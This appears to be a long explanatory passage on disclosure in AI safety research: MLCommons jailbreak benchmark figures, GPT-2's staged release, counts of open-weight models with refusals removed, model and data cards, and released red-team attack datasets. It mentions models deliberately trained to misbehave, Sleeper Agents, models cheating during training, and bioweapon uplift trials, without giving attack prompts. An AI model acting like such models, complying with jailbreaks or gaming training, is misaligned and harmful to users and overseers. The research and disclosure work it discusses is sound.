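**Weapons and child exploitation.** Results for weapons of mass destruction will probably never be published in more detail than a single figure pooled over all systems. In v1.0, systems gave unsafe replies to 3.65% of plain requests in this category and 17.85% of requests reworked with jailbreaks. Readers can tell that safeguards weakened considerably, but not which system was weakest. FAR.AI's leaderboard, by contrast, gives separate figures for each model on weapons and offensive hacking.

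Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it was the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that separate results for each system in this category would help organisations that respond to such exploitation, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future. Offenders could also use those results to choose a system, so the decision depends on whether the responders would gain more than the offenders. MLCommons relied on the experts' judgement and gives no measurements of either gain.

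MLCommons gave the systems' developers 14 days' notice and sent preliminary results and its proposed disclosure policy to members of its working group and outside experts. Child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed its approach to that category. Maple and colleagues give only one example of the audit access being used, a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons's own member organisations. An auditor with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing.

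### Why MLCommons won't rank systems by type of harm

MLCommons doesn't publish each system's results by category of harm. It adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't meet this condition because of the number of requests and the accuracy of the judge.

Eight systems each answered 24 plain requests per category, giving 192 replies. The 3.65% baseline for weapons is therefore seven unsafe replies across eight systems, so at least one system had none. Using the Wilson interval, a system with no unsafe replies out of 24 could have a true rate of up to 14%, and a system with one could have a true rate of about 1% to 20%. A ranking would put the first system ahead of the second on almost no evidence.

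Adding jailbreaks to the requests produces more replies, but the jailbreak versions are variations on the same 24 requests, so they add less information than the same number of new requests would.

The judge is the harder problem. It marked 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe when tested on replies that people had labelled. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few unsafe replies, which tends to increase false alarms. It gives a yes-or-no verdict without a confidence score, so any margin of error MLCommons could compute would leave out the judge's mistakes.

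Readers can't simply correct the published figures for these errors. If the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies throughout the benchmark, as it did on the labelled replies, even eight perfectly safe systems would have appeared unsafe 37.9% of the time. The actual figure under attack was 18.65%, so the false-alarm rate must have been much lower in the benchmark, and it may have differed between systems. Maple and colleagues warn that the error may vary in this way and advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

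The human labels are also imperfect. Nine reviewers agreed closely on whether 40 replies were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but one person labelled most of the remaining 819 alone. For the next version, MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels, a new judge and a broader choice of test requests.

### GPT-2's staged release

Researchers faced similar questions about a whole model in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would misuse it and at first released only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters in November.

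*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release of GPT-2, explains that the delays were meant to give people time to study each version before the next one appeared. OpenAI also shared the model with selected partners. The staged release served as a test, because OpenAI wrote in an August 2019 update that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to release the full model.

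At the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that motivated people could build similar models themselves. It also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that detectors became more accurate and robust when trained on that text. Defenders therefore had a reason to want the full model, or at least a large sample of its text.

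Some experts questioned the delay at the time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the delay wasn't very useful because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released a model in stages. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in the same article that AI researchers needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them.

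The harms feared from GPT-2 didn't appear. The model may never have been very dangerous, alternatives may have made the delay in releasing it irrelevant, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. With only one release and nothing to compare it with, nobody can tell these explanations apart. GPT-2 is now outdated and tiny by current standards, so restricting its weights would protect nobody. The most useful result of its release is the procedure of releasing a model in steps, with stated conditions for stopping.

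Developers mostly chose instead to test models, train them to refuse harmful requests and then release them. In April 2026, however, Anthropic restricted a model, Claude Mythos Preview, initially to defensive security work. Eleven partner organisations received access, and more than 40 others could use it to scan important software. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, because the model had already found thousands of severe flaws in real software. The delay also gave defenders the specific task of repairing those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

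### Models without refusals are already public

The case for withholding a jailbreak is weaker if attackers can download a model that doesn't need one. They often can, because people have modified open-weight models to remove or weaken their refusals, and several teams have counted these modified versions.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024. The totals differ because the studies define and count these models differently,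 but the two sources that compare dates both show rapid growth.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests and found that they complied far more often than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2% of requests on average. 10a Labs gives the study's figure for the altered models as 74.1%.

MLCommons tested eight systems, all open-weight, including models from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. People have altered models from all three families to remove their restrictions, so publishing the attack prompts would do little to help someone who wants an unrestricted version of one of them. Protecting the eight systems is a weaker reason to withhold the prompts than keeping the benchmark useful or preventing attacks on private models, where the prompts might still work.

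A jailbreak for a leading private model is more valuable to an attacker than one for an open-weight model. The International AI Safety Report, cited by Michigan Public, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best private ones, so withholding such a jailbreak can keep the newest abilities out of an attacker's reach, but perhaps only for some months.

The growth in altered models also gives some evidence that releasing a ready-made tool matters more than publishing the idea behind it. Researchers published the basic idea behind one way of altering models in 2024, but applying it took some expertise. In late 2025, somebody released software that automated the job. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month in the 22 months before that release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups producing them grew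 from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The software probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase, since it accounted for 54% of new altered models in early 2026. If its share was about the same throughout the period after its release, people made roughly 155 models a month without it, well above 89. Even so, the increase suggests that withholding a finished tool can slow the spread of a technique whose general idea is already public.

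Applications that use these models show the same pattern. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on GitHub. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in altered models and coincided with the spread of a service that made them easy to install.

These numbers measure availability and are weak evidence of harm. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but it used a single automated classifier and did not measure its accuracy. Developers can't see how people use a model on their own computers, so evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

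Withholding an attack script protects less than it used to if the paper fully describes the attack, because software such as *Jailbreak Foundry* can now write the script from the description. Researchers who want to keep an attack from unskilled people have to consider what the paper's text contains as well as what they upload.

### What defenders and other researchers lose

Secrecy can leave defenders unprepared. MLCommons would tell developers in general terms how a failure works and which safety property it affects, but keep the test prompts protected. A large company can often find its own examples from that description. A small developer, or a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers, may not have the staff to do so. Researchers who share material privately are also less likely to include these defenders.

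Withholding prompts, code and data makes results harder to replicate, though publishing them wouldn't solve the whole problem. MLCommons had trouble reproducing some published success rates when it built its own versions of known attacks. Studies had defined success differently, some had tested older and weaker models, and some attacks tuned for one model worked poorly on others. The original prompts would help to separate these causes, but two teams with the same prompts could still disagree about what counts as success.

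In MLCommons's results, attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the drop doesn't prove that models have become safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Outsiders can't rerun the version 1.0 attacks on the older systems to find out how much each change mattered.

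Errors can also go unnoticed when material is withheld. After testing, MLCommons discovered that one of its attacks had used a model that was also one of the eight systems tested. This may have made that system look weaker than it was, although MLCommons calculated that removing the attack would not change the system's grade. Readers know about the overlap only because MLCommons reported it. JailbreakBench's files are public, so anyone can check them for such a mistake.

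If prompts are published, developers can train models on them. Chao and colleagues welcome this, but Maple and colleagues think it damages the benchmark. A model trained this way may learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests, and its score would still improve.

Both views are right about different uses of the same prompts. Prompts can help train a model or test it, but they work poorly as a test once developers have trained on them. JailbreakBench reduces this problem by banning submitted attacks and defences from using its judge, and it flags defences that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests. Neither measure prevents developers from training on the prompts.

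Some options fall between open release and withholding. Maple and colleagues mention SORRY-Bench, a refusal test whose makers gate the dataset and publish it in numbered versions, and JBDistill, which regenerates prompts so that training on earlier ones helps less. MLCommons could also publish attacks when it retires them from the official test. Developers could then train on them and other researchers could check old results, while the current test stayed secret. However, a retired attack may still work on open-weight models, so somebody would have to check each one before releasing it.

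### Choosing a level for each file

The parcel-scam researcher can choose a different policy for each part of her study. She can publish her scoring rules, the spreadsheet of 200 graded attempts and the soup-recipe experiment, since none of them helps a fraudster. Other researchers can use them to check her arithmetic and repeat the harmless part of her work.

Her 42 successful scam messages should be available only for audit. Fraud investigators can judge them under her supervision, and hardly anyone else needs the exact wording. If other teams want to train scam detectors, she could offer a larger sample through gated access with manual approval, provided she has time to read the applications. She should state the access conditions in the dataset's data card.

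A researcher who has found a jailbreak gives it to the chatbot's developer and leaves a copy with a third party, so that access doesn't depend on her. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, she tests whether the jailbreak works on other models. If it doesn't, she can publish it. If it still works on private models, it stays with the third party. If it works only on open-weight models, she has to consider whether it gives people anything they can't already get from the altered versions available to download.

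The researcher doesn't release the script that runs the jailbreak in bulk. Another researcher or an experienced criminal can write one in an afternoon, so withholding it mainly slows down beginners. That benefit is small and shrinking, but publishing the script would add even less to the evidence for her claim.

Her paper should state the access level she chose for each file, who decides on requests and when she will review the choice. Conference reviewers can then question each decision separately, and readers will know where to ask for anything they can't find.

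## What should a model card say about intended use and risk?

Many people who download a model never read its paper. They look at the web page that hosts the file, where the main text is usually the model card, a short document that describes what the model is, what it is for, how its developers tested it and what risks it carries. If researchers have trained a model to lie or give bad advice, the card may be the only warning they see.

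Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They pointed out that biased errors in commercial face recognition and other systems had come to light only after companies put the systems into use. They wanted each model to come with a card of one or two pages and nine sections, similar to the sheets of test results that come with electronic components.

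| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Conditions that may change performance, such as groups of people, equipment or surroundings |
| Metrics | What the developer measured, with what cut-offs and what uncertainty |
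| Evaluation data | The test sets, and why the developer chose them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least a basic outline |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, precautions, especially worrying uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else, such as groups missing from the tests |

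### Uses, test results and harms

One of the two sample cards in the proposal covers a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is. The card lists two intended uses, supporting human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments, and excludes fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. These exclusions are useful because a busy website might well try both. A line such as "do not use this model to cause harm" doesn't help, because honest users wouldn't have considered doing so and dishonest users will ignore it.

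Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope entry on warning labels for food and toys. Some of these entries warn about uses at which the model fails. Their sample card for a smile detector, for example, rules out detecting emotions, because people labelled the training photos by how faces looked, not by how anyone felt. Other entries forbid uses at which the model would succeed, such as writing scam messages. A user who ignores such a ban gets what they wanted, so the card should also state what else stands in their way, such as an approval process or a file that the developer kept back.

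The evaluation sections matter because an average can hide the cases that cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of the toxicity classifier and found that the earlier one performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The later version performed much more evenly across such terms, which is why they want a new card with every release. For harmful behaviour, the factors to report separately are more likely to be topic, language and conversation length. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 6 of 300 single questions (2%) and in 42 of 100 long conversations (42%). Its overall rate of 12% (48 of 400) would overstate the risk for single questions and understate it for long conversations.

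The card should also state the cut-off for counting a reply as harmful. The four replies that the parcel-scam researcher graded earlier scored 0, 0, 0.375 and 1. Half of them count as harmful with a cut-off of 0.25, but only a quarter do with a cut-off of 0.5. Moving a cut-off also trades one kind of error for another, and people disagree about which is worse. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the watchers mainly want to avoid missing anyone and the people being watched mainly want to avoid false matches. They recommend publishing every error rate and explaining which one the developer prioritised.

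In the card's ethical considerations section, developers should try to identify who could be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If they can't tell, they should write that they considered the question and don't know the answer. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) suggest in *Model Cards Revisited* that published cards treat ethics weakly partly because the original proposal left this section vague and put it near the end. If a model can do harm, its card should put the risks near the top, beside the intended uses.

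### When the model misbehaves on purpose

The original model card format was designed for developers who want their model to work well. Researchers also release models trained to misbehave, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, and some entries have a different meaning for these models.

When a model has been trained to behave harmfully, the main result on its card is a failure rate. The card should also give the rate before that training, so that readers can interpret the result. It should report behaviour on topics that the training didn't cover, because a user who knows that a model gives bad gardening advice may still trust it about medicines. If a cue in the prompt sets off the behaviour, the card should normally disclose the cue, since users need to know it to avoid the behaviour and an attacker can't use it on any other model.

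Warnings also get separated from models. A programmer can load a model by its name without opening the page, so the name should contain the warning. People also repackage models, and may leave the original card behind. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a longer safety card for open-weight models. Under their template, the safety findings apply only to one release, and anyone who trains the model further must test it again and update or replace the card. Developers also list which other models supplied training data or feedback, since a model can inherit habits from them. Other models could likewise inherit habits from a model built to misbehave, so its developer should ask users to label any text it generates so that nobody trains on it by accident.

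The template has fields for the effort needed to get past the model's safety training and for the method that worked best. On a public card, the developer should give the effort and the general category of attack but leave out the method itself.

Interpretability features need a different kind of card because they are directions inside somebody else's model and can't do anything without it. The card should give the exact model version and layer, how much of the variation in activations the features account for, and how well their labels predict when the features activate. An important out-of-scope use is treating a feature labelled "fraud" as a fraud detector without testing it. The risk section should cover steering, including which features the developer removed, by what rule, and at what strength steered replies start to contain false claims.

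### A specimen card

Suppose a laboratory trains a small open-weight model to give wrong gardening advice, to test whether ordinary safety training removes the behaviour. The wrong advice is a benign stand-in for more harmful behaviour. The laboratory, the model and the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | BadGardener-3B, version 1.0: a research model that gives wrong advice on purpose |
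| Purpose | To test whether safety training removes a bad habit that developers trained into a model |
| Users | Researchers who study how training changes a model's behaviour |
| Forbidden uses | Advising anyone who doesn't know that the advice may be wrong; serving as a general assistant; generating training data without a label that names this model |
| Origin | The lab trained an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters on 6,000 gardening questions with wrong answers. The behaviour needs no cue |
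| Gardening questions | Wrong advice in 430 of 500 replies (86%, interval 83% to 89%). Original model: 10 of 500 (2%, interval 1% to 4%) |
| Health and money questions | Harmful advice in 35 of 500 replies (7%, interval 5% to 10%). Original model: 5 of 500 (1%, interval 0.4% to 2%) |
| Testing | Two people graded one reply to each question, in English. A third settled disagreements |
| Not tested | Other languages, longer conversations, use with tools, the effects of further training |
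| Withheld | The 35 harmful replies on health and money, because nobody needs them to repeat the experiment. Training data, test questions and grading rules are public |
| Access | The lab approves each applicant |
| Contact | A shared lab address, with a reply within five working days |
| Withdrawal | The lab will remove the files if somebody offers the model to the public as an adviser, or if a new test finds harmful health or money advice in more than 15% of replies. It will review the release every year. Copies that people have downloaded will remain |

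The row on health and money matters most for safety. The lab trained the model only on gardening, yet harmful advice also became more common on these serious subjects, and the two intervals don't overlap. This row is the reason for the approval process and the ban on using the model as an assistant.

Before anything has gone wrong, the withdrawal conditions commit the lab to withdrawing the model if they are met. The 15% figure is a judgement, and another lab might choose 10%, but stating a figure lets outsiders test the model against it and ask the lab to keep its word.

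### What published cards contain

Hugging Face offers a template for model cards, but developers decide how much of it to fill in. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards available on the site in July 2024. They searched for headings on subjects such as risk, bias, limitations and misuse, and found a relevant section in 64,116 cards. About 85% of those sections (54,448) had no substantive information on risk, and 52,983 were just the unfilled template. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had substantive information on risk. Many of these were copies of each other, and only 2,672 had risk sections with unique text.

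Rao and colleagues also found real content on risk in at least 13% of an earlier collection of 32,111 cards from October 2022. They suggest that the share fell because many newer models are modified versions of well-known ones, and their developers reuse the original risk section. That explanation is speculative, but if it's right, the quality of a few original cards matters a great deal, because thousands of others repeat their risk sections.

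Studies of smaller and more selective samples give higher figures. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked 100 Hugging Face cards of different types. Over 90% described the model's architecture, about 65% mentioned a safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. The safety entries were often superficial.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had what they call safety-specific fields. That figure is generous because they identified safety information by searching for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions "reasoning capabilities" would count. The 256 models counted in that category therefore may not all have cards that discuss weapons.

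*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models collected on 28 February 2026. The typical card had 451 words among the most-downloaded tenth and about 230 to 240 among unpopular models. A keyword check of 18 popular cards that the paper examined more closely found content on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them. This is only a rough indication, since the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 84%.

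Chae and colleagues found no link between downloads and the amount of safety documentation. This finding and Wu and colleagues' result can both be true, because Chae and colleagues compared the top 500 models with each other, while Wu and colleagues compared popular models with unpopular ones and measured the length of the whole card. Within the top 500, the developer's identity predicted the amount of safety documentation better than downloads did, with Meta's and Google's cards containing more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

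Information that a card does contain may be hard to find. In the documentation that Mamirov and colleagues analysed, information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings. This is a serious problem for software that reads cards. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used such software to produce a machine-readable record for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The records listed technical limitations for 16.74% of models, a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%, and an intended use for none. The software probably failed to extract intended uses, because people who read cards got a very different result.

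Developers who do describe risks often overlook those most relevant to this subject, such as malicious use. Rao and colleagues sorted 37,401 mentions of risk by type, using a language model whose classifications agreed with human ones 84% of the time. About 44% concerned discrimination and toxic content, 37% concerned failures and technical limits, and only 4% concerned malicious use. In a public database of real incidents, malicious use accounted for over 22% of the harms, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone for 15%. The database relies on news reports, which probably favour scams over slow or invisible harms, but the gap is large. Many of the developers' risk statements were also too vague to act on, such as "makes mistakes". Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk statement at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur.

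Model cards describe precautions even less often. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared 26 guidelines on AI ethics with ten model cards. The guidelines often called for an explanation of the developers' security and privacy measures, but the cards rarely gave one, though six of them assessed the risks of using the model.

Software can now draft the missing cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models from their files and papers. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and most errors in the others were minor. The drafts differed more from the human-written cards in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. A developer of a harmful model shouldn't leave those sections to software, because plausible text could mislead readers more than a blank template.

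### GPT-4chan and the limits of a stated purpose

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who makes videos about AI, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on several years of posts from a section of the anonymous message board 4chan notorious for racist abuse. He let bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, post there without telling the board's users, and put the weights on Hugging Face.

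The model's card presented it as a possible research tool for studying discussion in anonymous online communities and for detecting toxic text. Hugging Face kept the page online but disabled access to the model. In its notice, it referred to the model's research scope and described it as misuse to generate hate speech with the model or spam on sites that prohibit bots. Several hundred academics signed a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the bots, while accepting that researchers can have good reasons to train a model on toxic text.

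The card listed legitimate purposes, but that left open whether the model should be available for anyone to download. Researchers could have studied it through approved access, and a toxicity detector could have used its scores without the weights being public. The posts were already public, but releasing the trained weights saved others the work of training a similar model.

Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model only after careful review found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. Without such a review, a card records only what the developer hopes people will do. The specimen card would be stronger if it also named the person or committee that approved the release and explained why the model's purpose requires releasing the weights.

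### How system cards report dangerous abilities

Companies that release leading models usually publish system cards, which can be well over a hundred pages long. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents for five models from 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests by several outside organisations, biological risk assessments and cybersecurity stress tests. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on the behaviour of the whole system, with sections on risks from models that act on their own and on attempts to cheat during training.

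Model cards have to report whether a model could help someone build a weapon without themselves helping anyone build one. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter protections, so it released the model with them.

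Readers learn what the task was, how the groups differed, how large the effect was and what the company did about it. The company sensibly withholds the plans and the detailed marking scheme, but without them readers can't judge whether a plan that scored 63% would work or is only well written. Small groups also make the ratio uncertain. A company can reduce these doubts by having outside experts mark the plans, publishing an interval for the ratio, and stating before the trial what ratio would trigger stricter protections.

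Model cards report other results only as categories. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Attackers learn very little from a category, but outsiders also find it hard to dispute, so developers should explain in the card what evidence would have led to a different category.

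Mamirov and colleagues score public documentation for completeness, with safety evaluation and critical risks making up 45% of the total. Three language models judge whether each item is detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. None of the three labels covers information that a developer withheld for a stated reason, so a company that described a weapons test in general terms for safety might lose marks. The score measures disclosure, so a model with a high score may still be dangerous.

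### What European and Californian law requires

Two sets of rules now cover the largest models, and both allow developers to keep sensitive details out of public documents.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Under Article 53, developers must give documentation to companies that build the models into their own products, and Chae and colleagues explain that following the EU's code of practice is one way to comply. The code includes a standard form covering training data, abilities, limitations and intended uses. Developers give the form to those companies and, on request, to regulators. It isn't a public model card, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it.

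Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty if they publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. A model card can often supply that information, as Chae and colleagues note. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

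For models with systemic risk, the code also requires developers to send a detailed safety report to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results and protections at a high level, and developers may remove anything that would weaken those protections or reveal sensitive commercial information.

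California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that deploys one must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card or model card.

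SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Researchers who aren't subject to the law could adopt the same rule for their own cards. A reader who knows that 35 replies were withheld, and why, can question the decision, and the lab can still produce the replies if an auditor asks.

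Few research models fall under either law's rules for the largest models, so the card for a model like BadGardener is mostly voluntary. Training takes very roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² operations. That is less than 1/500 of the European threshold for systemic risk and less than 1/5,000 of the Californian one.

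### Who has to obey a card?

A model card describes a model but does not contractually bind its users. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and also recommended outside audits. Developers can add a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses, and a licence, which sets the legal terms for copying and using the model. In the sample Chae and colleagues studied, 85% of models had an explicit licence but only 21.2% had a usage policy.

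The documents often contradict each other. About 61% of the models used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which software developers wrote to let anyone use their code for any purpose. Apache 2.0 sets conditions for passing the work on but doesn't list forbidden uses. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and the cards don't mention the policy. A user could reasonably argue that the licence permits uses that the policy forbids.

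A policy also needs users' agreement to bind them as a contract. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Gated access puts the developer in a stronger position because people must accept the terms before they download. Some developers write the restrictions into the licence, as Meta does for Llama, but a copyright licence may be weak if courts decide that copyright doesn't protect model weights. Even a valid contract is hard to enforce when the developer can't see what people do with the model on their own computers.

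Hosts can act more quickly. Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan without having to win a lawsuit. A host can act on a complaint from anyone, and it can remove a model, hide it from search results or restrict who can download it, but only on its own website.

Some critics doubt that disclosure helps at all. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory labels and privacy notices often fail to inform consumers, and warn that companies can publish safety measures that look impressive without making anything safer. Chae and colleagues answer that people who build on open-weight models are more technically skilled than the average consumer. That is a fair reply for companies and researchers, but hobbyists also download models, and they may read only the model's name and the first line of its card.

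A card can still prevent well-meaning people from causing harm. Most users of BadGardener would not want to damage anyone's finances or health, and a clear warning would stop them from installing it as a family assistant. For everyone else, the lab has to rely on its approval process and its licence. If it released the model under Apache 2.0 out of habit, it would permit every user to do what its own card forbids.

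## What should a data card say about a dataset of harmful prompts?

A data card records what a dataset contains, where it came from and what people may do with it. The parcel-scam researcher needs one if she wants to release 500 requests that ask a chatbot for help with fraud. Other researchers could use them to test whether a model refuses, or to train a filter. But someone could also train a model to comply with them, and a web crawler could copy them into a future chatbot's training data without anyone noticing.

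### Datasheets and data cards

The datasheet is the older form. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) named it after the sheets that come with electronic components. Their template, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, has more than 50 questions in seven groups.

| Group | What the creators explain | What this covers for harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, and who paid | Whether the purpose is testing, training or something else |
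| Composition | What each entry contains, including errors and upsetting material | Whether the file includes the model's replies |
| Collection process | Who did the work, for what pay, with what consent and ethical review | Whether the people who wrote the prompts agreed to publication |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed, and whether they kept the raw data | Which prompts they removed, and who holds the originals |
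| Uses | Past uses, possible uses and tasks to avoid | Whether anyone may train a model on the file |
| Distribution | Who gets the data, under what licence and legal restrictions | Access terms and export controls |
| Maintenance | Who hosts it, corrects it and looks after old versions | How to withdraw a dangerous entry |

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because a team that considers consent only afterwards may no longer be able to ask for it. An early draft put the legal and ethical questions in a separate section. Product teams tended to avoid that section, so Gebru and colleagues spread its questions across the others.

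Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed a shorter form at Google, described in *Data Cards* (2022). They worked with 12 teams to write 22 cards and merged the recurring questions into a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. Each row of the card covers one theme and becomes more detailed from left to right, so a hurried reader can stop early. The card is meant for anyone who has to make decisions about a dataset, including reviewers who never open the file.

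A datasheet mainly makes the creators think about their dataset, while a data card summarises the result for readers with different levels of expertise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls data cards "team-facing documentation", a narrower role than Pushkarna and colleagues intended. A researcher with harmful data can put a datasheet in the paper's appendix and a data card on the download page. She should also distinguish between information that nobody has and information that the creators have withheld, as readers asked Pushkarna and colleagues to do.

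Most dataset pages lack the information that matters most for harmful prompts. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) scored how completely pages on four public repositories covered each kind of information, from 0 to 1. Recommended uses scored 0.62, but uses to avoid scored 0.02. Corrections and the handling of old versions both scored 0.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concluded that datasheets need only a few more questions about security. For harmful prompts, it also seems worthwhile to state whether the dataset contains working attacks and how its creators try to keep it out of training data.

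### Two collections of attacks

Two companies have published large sets of human-written attacks, and they made different choices about what to include. Anthropic released its set with a full datasheet (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The data company Scale AI released Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, which *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) describes.

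| | Ganguli and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 38,961 attacks, successful or not | 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts |
| Writers | 324 crowdworkers in the United States | Experienced professional testers |
| Model replies | Included | Removed |
| Other information | The writer's own rating of success, an automated harm score, and topic tags for 1,000 attacks | The main tactic, the time taken, one model setting and the writer's comments |
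| Removed | Text that matched a filter for personal data | All replies, and many items on biological, chemical and cyber security |
| Access | Public | Public |

Ganguli and colleagues published their arguments for and against releasing their attack data. They argued for release because other researchers could use the attacks to build safety classifiers, and few could afford to collect their own. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total to at least ten times that. Their arguments against release were that someone could train a harmful model on the data, readers might find it upsetting, some personal details might remain, the attacks might reveal weaknesses in deployed systems, and Anthropic could get bad publicity.

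A dataset that saves an honest laboratory $600,000 also saves a malicious one the same amount. This was a more serious worry in 2022 than it is now, when anyone can download a model without refusals. Ganguli and colleagues decided that the benefits of releasing their dataset outweighed the risk, but they regretted having to decide largely on their own.

Li and colleagues argued that their release added little risk because many other handwritten jailbreaks already circulate. To reduce the risk further, they removed the replies and sensitive items, and had lawyers check the rest against American export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Before publishing, they also informed the researchers whose defences they had tested.

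Of these precautions, leaving out the dangerous subjects probably protects the public most. Removing the replies does less, because anyone with access to the same model can send it the prompts and may get similar replies. It also prevents outsiders from repeating the check by human reviewers and an automated classifier that each jailbreak succeeded.

### What to write in each field

**Origin.** The card should say which prompts the team wrote, which it copied from other test sets, and which it collected from real users, who may not have agreed to publication. It should also state how many people wrote the prompts. In Anthropic's dataset of 38,961 attacks, about 50 crowdworkers wrote about 80% of the attacks, and some reused templates, so the dataset contains far fewer separate ideas than attacks.

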